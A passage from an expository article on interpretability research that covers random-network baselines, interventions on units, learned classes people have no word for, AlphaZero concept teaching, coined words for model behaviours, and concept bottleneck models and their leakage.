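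Some comparisons have separated trained models from random ones more clearly. In earlier research, trained one-layer models scored clearly higher than random ones, and autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The gap was also wider for the smallest of the Pythia models. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend random networks as a routine comparison and regard the usual scores as useful but insufficient.

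*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixes parts of the autoencoder, rather than the model, at random values and trains the rest. It reports interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained autoencoders. In one of the strictest versions, which fixes each feature's response at random, roughly 30% of features still scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 for one feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a direction that is especially important in the model.

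For the dog unit, the tester can search an untrained copy of the classifier for the unit that best fits "dog, wolf or fox facing the camera". The tester should use the best-fitting unit because the original label was also chosen for its good fit. If the best untrained unit has an F1 of 0.15, much of the original's 0.85 must come from training. If it has an F1 of 0.80, the label probably describes some simple pattern that these images share.

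### Changing the unit's activity

None of these tests shows how the rest of the network uses the unit. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that in vision models, the images that activate a feature most strongly may look coherent even if the feature doesn't affect the output. To find out how the network uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit's activity and compare the result with a prediction written down beforehand.

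If the dog unit helps the classifier recognise dogs that face the camera, setting the unit to zero should make the classifier miss some of them. Suppose 85 such dogs activate the unit, and the classifier recognises 80 of them normally but only 62 with the unit set to zero. Suppose also that setting any one of 20 other units with similar activity to zero makes the classifier miss at most three more dogs. The drop of 18 is then evidence that the dog unit matters for recognising dogs. If the classifier still recognised 80 dogs but confused indoor scenes with outdoor ones, the prediction based on the label would be wrong.

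Setting a unit to zero changes nothing on images where its activity was already zero. The tester should therefore also raise the unit's activity on other images, such as cats facing the camera, and see whether "dog" becomes a more likely answer. A value the unit reaches on real images of dogs is better than a very high one, which may push the network into a state that no real image produces.

Huang and colleagues used their test, which swaps neuron values between prompts, to check GPT-4's descriptions on tasks involving locations, numbers, verbs and expressions of time. In the location task, for example, values taken from a prompt about France should make the model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Paris". The researchers swapped the values of a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose descriptions best matched the concept.

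On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though those described as responding to numbers had somewhat more. Changing whole layers did alter the answers, so the concepts were present in the network. Neurons chosen for being active on the relevant words and silent on others had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top fifth chosen this way accounted for about 80% of the effect of changing them all. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered.

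Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the predicted answer. They take this as a sign that neurons are the wrong thing to label, since a concept may be spread over hundreds of them. A failed intervention on one unit may therefore mean that the label is wrong, that the task does not need the unit, or that other units carry the same information. A success is easier to interpret if changing other units does not have the same effect.

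Interventions can also suggest labels. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision model a blank white image, switches on one feature, and has an attached language model describe the image. The label is therefore based on the feature's effect rather than on a collection of images. Because the intervention produced the label, an independent test needs a different method, such as near misses.

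### Which test supports which standard

| Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples, feature visualisations, or choosing between extreme images | The label fits the clearest examples |
| New examples across the whole range, near misses and rival labels | The label has the right boundary |
| Changing the unit's activity | The label predicts what the rest of the model does |
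| Retraining from another random start | The class or feature does not depend on one training run |
| Comparison with a random network | The class or feature comes from training |

Comparisons with retrained or random networks do not directly test any of the three standards, because a label can accurately describe a class that arose by accident or without learning. An intervention cannot replace the boundary tests either. In the invented example, switching off the unit makes the classifier miss dogs, as the label "dog" predicts, even though the unit is inactive for more than three-quarters of the dogs in the collection.

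## Learned classes for which people have no word

Sometimes a class reappears after retraining and has a regular effect on the network's output, but every label for it fails the boundary tests. The class is then stable and useful to the model, and the remaining question is why no label fits.

### Four reasons for a missing label

The reader may have no word for a learned class because they lack expertise. Someone who doesn't play chess may see nothing in common between positions in which one piece attacks two others at once, but a club player would recognize a fork in each.

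A language may lack a word for something people already recognise. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch word "gezelligheid", a warmth and cosiness in company that takes a whole phrase to express in English.

People may be able to learn the class only from examples, as they learn to recognise a friend's voice without being able to describe it. Or they may not be able to learn it at all.

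| Reason | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| The reader lacks expertise | Specialists who see the examples separately give the same name, and it passes the boundary tests |
| The language lacks a word | People who get a written description but no examples sort new cases correctly |
| People can learn the class only from examples | Written descriptions fail, but people who practise on examples sort new cases correctly |
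| No person can learn the class | People with different backgrounds stay at chance after long practice, however the examples are displayed |

The test cases have to be new, because people can memorise the ones they practised on, and there have to be enough of them to distinguish learning from guessing. Someone who guesses on 100 images, half of them in the class, has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right, so among 30 people who are all guessing, about one will reach that score.

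Nobody can fully establish the last reason, that people can't learn the class, because a failure rules out only the kinds of training already tried. A polysemantic unit can also look unlearnable if people search for one thing that all its inputs share. Researchers should therefore check whether the inputs fall into separate groups, such as cats and the fronts of cars, before concluding that people can't learn the class.

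### Text, images and familiar concepts

One argument for studying image models is that language models make learned classes look easier to name than they generally are. Text is already divided into human concepts, because its words reflect distinctions that the writers' culture found useful. A model that predicts text has to represent many of those distinctions, so many of its features match existing words.

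Pixels have no such divisions. A program that generates pictures has to show correctly how light passes through a curtain or how a sleeve folds at the elbow. Most people can see whether it has succeeded, but they have few words for what they are judging. Painters, photographers and lighting technicians have words for some of it, but probably only a small part.

Researchers often look for the part of a network that computes a concept they already have, or count a feature as interpretable if they recognise what it responds to. "Interpretable" then often means only "familiar", and a feature that responds to a regular but unfamiliar pattern counts as a failure. A low share of interpretable features may therefore partly reflect how unfamiliar a model's classes are. Network Dissection is an extreme case because it uses a fixed list of names.

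The most serious objection to treating unnamed features as unfamiliar concepts is that it can excuse any failure of interpretation. A jumble of unrelated inputs, or an accident of one autoencoder's random start, could be defended in the same way. Anyone who claims that a nameless class is real therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on recognising it. The class should reappear after retraining and affect the model's output, and a person or another network should be able to learn it from examples and apply it to new cases.

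Text and images also differ less than the argument implies. People choose what to photograph and tend to put a whole object in the middle of the frame, so photographs, like text, partly reflect how people divide up the world. And a language model can combine words into classes that have no word of their own.

### Patterns that predict but that people don't see

Some of the best evidence for nameless classes in images comes from adversarial examples. These are images changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many such changes alter patterns that do predict the right answer on ordinary images.

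"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as any function that gives each image x a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image.

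Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the class on 80% of images. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an invisible change to the image can set the feature to either value, an adversary can lower this score to −1, so the feature is useful but not robust. A second feature might match the class on only 70% of images, for a usefulness of 0.4, but withstand every small change. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it favors the first feature, although people can see only the second.

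Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled to people to test whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary pictures. They took a picture, chose a target class, and changed the pixels slightly until a standard classifier assigned the picture to that class. The altered picture might look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

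| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, the same wrong target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. A possible flaw in the random version is that the alterations add a little visible evidence for the new label, and a later analysis found a small effect of this kind. The fixed version is more convincing because if every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns the visible signs of a dog will call ordinary dogs cats. Learning visible features therefore lowers the classifier's test score, yet it still reached 43.7%.

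Different networks seem to pick up similar patterns of this kind from the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights rather than a class that people have no word for.

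Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans, but their experiments trained only networks, so they don't show that people couldn't learn to use these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people might miss the features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because they can't grasp a pattern spread over the whole image. Increasing the pattern's contrast would help distinguish these two explanations. If people could then learn to sort new images, the obstacle would have been eyesight.

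Some of the patterns may be close to familiar concepts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible, robust ones. A person might eventually describe such a pattern as, for example, a fine detail of fur. Other non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset that are not entangled with robust patterns and might have no meaning outside the dataset.

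Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to a model as long as the model relies on such patterns. In both cases, a label such as "dog's ear" may describe the visible part of a class while the network's answer depends on something else.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Chess is a more hopeful case, in which people seem to have learned classes that nobody could name well. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that human players might lack.

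They first compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In one layer of the network, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the grandmasters', although AlphaZero's raw positions varied in slightly fewer directions (728, compared with 730). This suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something that the human games did not.

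To find individual concepts, researchers took a position and compared the line of play AlphaZero selected with poorer lines from its search. For each concept, they looked for a direction in the layer's activity, using as few units as possible, along which the selected line scored at least as high as the poorer ones at every step. Other positions that met the same condition served as examples of the concept.

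The candidate concepts then had to pass two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new examples of it after training on a few. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from directions found in AlphaZero's games than from those found in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

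Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of about 50 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of about 50 afterwards. Every grandmaster improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

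One concept that AlphaZero learned is hard to name. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square, while AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke a pawn move before retreating to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to push a pawn away from its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, but concede that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterward.

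An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes a concept involving giving up material for space, which one grandmaster apparently didn't learn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one.

Schut and colleagues call the results a proof of concept because there were so few participants. They also note that the grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated positions would have tested this. The study had no such group, but they did make the comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

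The study also doesn't show which of the four reasons applies. The grandmasters learned from examples, and there was no comparison group taught with written descriptions alone. A good enough description might also have worked, which would mean the language lacked only a word.

### What people and models find similar

Researchers can also look for unfamiliar classes by comparing which things people and models group together. In an odd-one-out test, a person or model sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong, leaving the two it treats as most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes such a comparison by Google DeepMind.

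People and vision models both choose the cake as the odd one out among images of a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake. When the images show a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish but most models choose the cat, apparently because of its background colour and texture. Lampinen and Greff report this kind of mismatch across many models, including some trained without labels.

The team then retrained models to agree better with people. Cognitive scientists had already collected millions of human judgements, but these covered only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a large model without making it forget much of what it had learned. The team therefore left one large model unchanged and trained a small adapter on top of it to match the human judgements. This "teacher" produced millions of human-like judgements about a million other images, which the team used to retrain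 other models. In the retrained models, pictures of two dogs moved closer together and pictures of an owl and a truck moved further apart.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a preprint of the study, reports results from new odd-one-out tests. In one, the retrained models agreed with people's choices on 65.7% to 68.6% of triplets, while people agreed with each other on 61.9%. Retraining nearly doubled the best model's score, so that model must have scored about 35% before, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

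A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 70% of people pick the starfish and 30% pick the cat, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the starfish agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

The retrained models were also better at learning a category from a single image and at handling unfamiliar kinds of pictures, so at least some of the human groupings were useful to them. The original mismatch wasn't a sign that the models had found something better. But retraining changes a model's classes, so naming the new ones doesn't explain what the original model had grouped together, or why.

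### Two hypotheses about shared concepts

How often nameless classes should occur depends on whether different learners tend to find the same concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do, because the world can be summarised in only a few good ways. For example, to predict how a gas will affect something across the room, one needs to know its temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule. If the hypothesis is right, people and many kinds of AI system should arrive at roughly the same summaries, and most classes useful to a model should match a concept that people have or could easily learn.

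According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike in which things they place close together. This should happen even if one network learns from images and another from text, because all their data come from the same world. Supporters of the hypothesis report measurements that show such a trend. Because the hypothesis is about models, it predicts shared concepts with people only if human minds are subject to the same pressures.

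AlphaZero gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activity, although it never saw a human game and was not rewarded for human-like play. The networks that developed units for aeroplanes or kitchen objects without labels for them also give the hypothesis some support.

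The imperceptible patterns seem to fit only one of the two hypotheses. Networks of different designs learned similar patterns, as the Platonic hypothesis would predict, but people don't seem to use them at all. In the odd-one-out results, many different models also departed from human judgements in the same direction. Models can therefore become more like each other without becoming easier for people to interpret.

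A defender of natural abstractions could reply that a pattern which disappears after a tiny change to the pixels was never a good summary of the world. This is reasonable, but the defender then has to say in advance which classes count as good summaries. Otherwise, anyone who found a class that people don't share could dismiss it as unnatural.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that larger models will not close the gap by themselves. They expect adversarial examples to persist, and they expect systems with superhuman abilities to have more concepts that people lack. The chess results fit the second prediction, though they also suggest that people can learn some of those concepts.

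### Coining new words

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for classes that no existing word fits. A new word can stand for a human concept that people want a model to follow, or for a class in the model that people want to understand. They acknowledge that a long description might serve the same purpose but argue that it would be clumsy. If people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they could hardly form words such as "houseboat".

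A new word also reminds people that the class may differ from the nearest human concept. Researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, so that readers don't assume it matches human sentiment in every case.

One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. Each training example is a request that contains the word, paired with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves exactly as before if nobody uses the new word.

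In one test, researchers had Gemma, a language model from Google, score its own responses, then trained a new word to stand for the ones it scored highly. Responses requested with "extremely" before the new word scored an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". The word worked in combination with others, though the difference was modest. Requests with "not" sometimes produced refusals, which suggested that Gemma scored refusals poorly.

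In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later asked models to explain their new words. They trained words for seven simple properties of an answer, such as being wrong, flattering or a single sentence long. They then asked the model what each word meant and put its explanation into a request in place of the word. A good explanation should change the answers in the same way as the word. The table shows how far the words and their explanations each moved the model from its ordinary behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

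| Property | New word | Longer explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A second model wrote the longer explanations by summarising the first model's replies to a set of questions. Those replies could exhibit the property as well as describe it, so a good score doesn't prove that the first model could explain what its word meant.

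In an informal trial, the model offered "lack" as one of several synonyms for the single-sentence word. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. An explanation can therefore pass their test even if a person learns almost nothing from it.

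Most of these words stood for properties that already have ordinary names. One exception was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would score as more probable than a reference answer. This property is hard to describe in terms of content or style. The smaller model produced such answers 67% of the time when the request contained the new word, compared with 28% when it was given five examples instead. These experiments did not test whether people could use the words.

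To test whether a coined word conveys understanding, one could teach it to people using answers that a model gave with and without the word. They should then be able to distinguish new answers that fit the word from those that don't, including near misses, and predict what the model will write when the word is combined with an unfamiliar phrase, such as "but with more numbers". They should also be able to teach the word to someone else.

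A second group should study the same answers without hearing the word. If this group sorts new answers as well as the first, people learned the class from the examples, and the word is useful mainly for talking about the class. If neither group does better than people who saw no examples, the word may control the model, but people have learned nothing about the model from it.

Near misses matter especially for the word that stood for more probable answers. Short answers in the training data were sometimes more probable, so a person might learn "short" instead and still do well on many examples. Long answers to which Gemini assigns high probability, and short ones to which it assigns low probability, would reveal the mistake. The model seems to have avoided it, because only about 4% of its answers were short when it was asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers.

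## Building models whose layers are easier to read

People usually name a model's classes after training has formed them. A designer can also choose some of the classes before training, so that at least part of a layer has names from the start. This requires labels and sometimes reduces accuracy, and most of these designs still leave much of the model unnamed.

### Predictions forced through named concepts

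In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor turns an input into values for a short list of concepts that people have chosen, and a label predictor uses only those values to make the final prediction. In the example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the concepts include "bone spurs" and the final prediction is the severity of arthritis. Someone who disagrees with a concept value can correct it and see whether the prediction changes.

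There are three ways to train the two steps. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values, and in sequential training it learns from the concept predictor's output. Joint training adjusts both steps together, with a weight that sets the importance of concept accuracy relative to task accuracy. In the 2020 experiments, all three had about the same task error as ordinary networks. That can only hold if the concepts capture the information needed for the task, or if the predicted concept values also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

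### Leakage

Suppose a bottleneck has one concept, "has wings", and must tell birds from aeroplanes, which are equally common. Every bird and aeroplane in the collection has wings, so the concept's true value is always 1 and can't distinguish them. Suppose also that the concept predictor gives every bird 0.95 and every aeroplane 0.85. If the program rounds these to hard values, both become 1 and the label predictor is right half the time. If it passes on the soft values, a cut-off at 0.9 separates the two perfectly. A reader then sees "has wings" next to every answer, which is true but doesn't explain why the model chose bird or aeroplane.

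This is leakage, in which a value named for one concept carries other information that the model uses. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, c is the hard concept value and ĉ the soft one. With wings, the hard value leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft value leaves none, so one bit leaks.

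Leakage can also spoil interventions. If a person sees a score of 0.85 for an aeroplane and correctly changes it to 1, the model's answer changes from "aeroplane" to "bird".

Early evidence came from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021), which applied interpretability methods to trained bottlenecks and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A model can therefore predict a concept accurately while relying on the wrong parts of the image. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) traced the problem to soft concept values and described cases in which the extra information in these values made the label predictor harder to interpret. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that this happens because computing soft concept values projects the data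 onto fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the data's structure even when this is unintended.

Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that adds concepts one at a time, starting with those whose true values correlate least with the answer. At each step, a simple classifier predicts the answer from the learned values, then from the true ones. If the predictions from the learned values are more accurate, those values are leaking. In the example with wings, the learned value gives 100% accuracy and the true value 50%.

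### Removing leakage, or keeping some of it

Hard values remove this kind of leakage. Independent training also limits it, because a label predictor that has only seen zeros and ones can't have learned what 0.85 means. An ordinary bottleneck must be able to predict each concept from its representation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) introduces the Minimal CBM, which must also be able to predict the representation from the concept. The concept is 1 for both birds and aeroplanes, so the best prediction of the representation is 0.90, which is off by 0.05 for each. Reducing this error pulls the two values together.

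*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses no trained label predictor. It argues that any difference in the model's confidence between two classes then comes only from concepts that belong to only one of them, and concludes that this eliminates leakage. The argument shows which concepts affect the answer, but not that the concept predictor uses the right part of the image, which was the problem Margeloiu and colleagues found.

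A strict bottleneck also performs much worse when any concept it needs is missing from its list. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary. The paper proposes controlling leakage with an extra training loss that penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts have been set to their true values. The model then has to use the named values as given and store any other information it needs where an intervention doesn't overwrite it.

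The main test used CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with only 22 concepts. A model trained with the extra loss, with 500 unnamed units beside the 22 named ones, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and predicted concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts also improved its answers. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two independent bottlenecks with different random starts (4.5). Without the extra loss, only 2.0 matched.

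These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but they are weaker evidence that the leaky model is as easy to interpret. The gain of almost 26 percentage points must come from information that the independent bottleneck's 22 values did not supply, and 500 small weights can have a large combined effect even if none of them ranks in the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. Such a list indeed cannot fully explain why the right answer is right, but a hard bottleneck computes its answer from the listed values alone, so a person can reproduce that answer even when it is wrong. The leaky model is the better choice for someone who mainly needs correct answers, but perhaps not for someone who has to audit each decision.

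### Splitting a broad concept into finer ones

Fine concepts are expensive to label. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes a way to find them in a model trained only on broad ones. The method starts from a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single value. For each concept, the network computes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector and mixes them according to the concept's probability, so at a probability of 0.8 the result is 0.8 times the "present" vector plus 0.2 times the "absent" vector.

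A concept's vector can encode more than whether the concept is present. If the task depends on which vegetables a picture shows, the vectors for "contains vegetables" may differ between onions and carrots, even though nobody labelled either. This extra information is leakage by the usual definition, and concept splitting uses it.

The program runs the trained model on all the training images and stores each concept's vector and probability. It divides the vectors at a probability of 0.5 and trains one sparse autoencoder on those where the concept is present and another on those where it is absent. Each feature the autoencoders learn is a candidate sub-concept. Images that activate the feature above a threshold are labeled as having that sub-concept. A person can then name the sub-concept by looking at the training images that activate the feature most strongly.

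Hill and colleagues automated the naming of features in most of their tests. They held back a set of known concepts, such as "the first digit is 6", and assigned each one to the feature that matched it best, if the match scored above 0.7. The score was the ROC-AUC, the chance that an image with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They had no such set for ImageNet, so they picked names with CLIP, a model that scores how well words fit pictures.

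They then trained a hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM) on the broad labels and the new ones. The model estimates the probability of a broad concept from the probabilities of its sub-concepts. If "contains apples" has a probability of 0.9 and "contains pears" 0.2, the first estimate for "contains fruit" is the larger of the two, 0.9. If the most likely sub-concept of "no fruit" has a probability of 0.3, the second estimate is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. The model uses the average of the two estimates, 0.8.

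| Dataset | Score for discovered sub-concepts | HiCEM accuracy | Concept embedding model | Plain bottleneck | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD (handwritten digits) | 0.93 | 92% | 92% | 23% | 94% |
| SHAPES (generated shapes) | 0.93 | 87% | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.85 | 74% | 76% | 65% | 80% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 0.88 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| PseudoKitchens (3D kitchen scenes) | 0.88 | 65% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
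| ImageNet (photographs) | No known labels | 78% | 79% | 77% | 77% |

The finer explanations lowered performance by at most two percentage points compared with the concept embedding model. A HiCEM with the same structure but no sub-concept labels scored 0.04 to 0.15 lower in the first column, so the labels helped. But that column covers only features that matched something in the bank. Regular features that nobody had anticipated were dropped before the final model was trained.

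Twenty people judged the ImageNet names in a study. They said a sub-concept was an example of its parent 60.6% of the time and the same thing as its parent another 7.3%. For random words, they gave one of these two answers 4.0% of the time. They agreed that an image with the new label showed the named concept in 54.8% of cases and disagreed in 38.7%, while for random images they agreed in 0.9%. Random words and images are a weak baseline, and a sub-concept that means the same as its parent adds nothing. The image question measures only precision, because nobody judged the images that should have had the label but did not. With 54.8% agreement, the names are useful first guesses that still need the boundary tests.

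Correcting sub-concepts usually improved the HiCEM's answers, though some corrections had no effect or made them very slightly worse. Telling the model that a sub-concept is present sets its sibling sub-concepts to zero, so a person can't confirm both the onions and the carrots in one picture. Hill and colleagues also say that autoencoders are not guaranteed to find meaningful concepts. Retrained autoencoders often learn different features, so it would be sensible to check that a sub-concept reappears after retraining before building it into a model.

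*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends the method to a third level. Each feature of the autoencoder gets its own small set of features, which can be active only when the parent is. "Contains fruit" might then divide into apples, and apples into red ones and others. On kitchen scenes made for the purpose, the discovered concepts scored 0.80 at the second level and 0.79 at the third. Accuracy was 58%, compared with 57% for the two-level model and 63% for an ordinary network. The other four datasets had no labels to check the third level. As in a dividing hierarchy of self-organising maps, a mistake near the top carries downward, because an apple that the parent feature misses can't activate "red apple". Some interventions on the discovered concepts again lowered accuracy.

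### Explanations at two levels without concept labels

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents HIL-CBM, a model that needs no concept labels. It gives a general answer such as "dog" and a specific one such as "Tibetan mastiff", each with its own concepts. If the dataset doesn't already group its classes, GPT-4 groups them, putting ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 general ones. GPT-4 also lists features for recognising the general classes. The concepts for the specific classes come from an earlier label-free model. A filter removes phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or rarely active. Training then pushes each unit's activity towards CLIP's score for how well its phrase fits each image.

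Two further losses link the levels. One encourages both sets of concepts to depend on the same region of the image, and the other penalises contradictory answers, such as "golden retriever" at one level and "cat" at the other. The table compares HIL-CBM with an earlier label-free bottleneck that has one level.

| Dataset | HIL-CBM, specific classes | One-level model, specific classes | HIL-CBM, general classes |
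|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 65.1% | 73.6% |
| CUB | 75.4% | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 47.6% | 43.7% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 72.0% | 81.5% |

Giving the one-level model as many concepts as HIL-CBM raised its ImageNet accuracy only to 72.1%, so the extra concepts don't account for the difference. In a study with 50 raters and 35 images, HIL-CBM's explanations scored 3.39 out of 5 for helping people understand the classification (compared with 2.85) and 3.38 for seeming accurate (compared with 2.84). These ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the raters could not see what each unit responds to.

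The two levels are also less connected than the word "hierarchical" suggests. Both sets of concepts come directly from the same network, so the general level is not built from the specific one, and neither explains the other. On ImageNet, the model's specific answer belonged to its chosen general class 84.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reader gets explanations for two incompatible answers. The method also needs concepts that a language model can put into words and that CLIP can recognise, which rules out many specialised subjects and every class for which people have no word.

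### A self-organising map inside a deep network

SOM-VAE needs no labels or words. Schlegel, Tavares and Seidl (2025) describe how it works in *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data*. One network compresses each input into a short vector, a self-organising map sorts these vectors, and a second network can turn a vector back into an input. The map's prototypes are lists of unlabelled values, but the second network turns each one into a typical input, such as a stretch of a patient's heart rate.

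SOM-VAE also learns how likely each unit is to follow another, as ToyArchitecture does with its clusters. A successor, T-DPSOM, adds forecasts and uncertainty estimates. On intensive care data, clinicians could follow a patient across the map from stable towards critical states. Schlegel and colleagues report that SOM-VAE matches or outperforms other deep clustering methods on images and medical data.

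A clinician still has to name the states and, as with any back-projection, compare each curve with the records of the patients assigned to that unit. Neighbouring units have similar compressed vectors, but this may or may not be the similarity a doctor cares about. The map does not explain how the first network produced those vectors.

### Fixing the place of one concept

Retraining a model on human similarity judgements shifts many of its classes at once. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, fix a single concept and let the others settle around it. Their network compresses colours into four values and reconstructs them. Every compressed vector z has a length of 1, and for colours labelled "red" training adds the penalty

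1 − z·v, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0)

which is zero when the vector points exactly along the first dimension. Another penalty keeps colours from bunching together. It raises the similarity of each pair to the hundredth power, so a pair with a similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37 and a pair with 0.9 adds almost nothing.

About 83 labels among 96,064 training examples were enough to put red in the chosen place in all 60 runs. In the main version, about 108 more labels moved vivid colours towards the first two dimensions, where the colours formed a colour wheel.

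Knowing where a network represents red makes it possible to remove it. Fraser and Wielopolski predicted that if they removed the red component while the network was running, it would produce mid-grey instead, with an error of 1/4. The measured error was 0.28, and other colours were unaffected. For permanent deletion, which sets the weights of that dimension to zero, they predicted an error of about 1/3 and measured 0.33. But this also destroyed cyan, with an error of 0.34, because cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel and was represented in the same dimension. A second design with five dimensions pushed all the other colours out of red's dimension during training, and deletion then removed only red. These figures come from the best run in each set of 60.

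Even a dimension that a designer has reserved for one concept can come to represent another unless something prevents it. An earlier post on the experiment, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, acknowledges that the setting was easy. Colours already have a simple geometry, the networks had a few hundred parameters, and examples of deception are much harder to label than examples of red.

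### The case for architectures that are readable from the start

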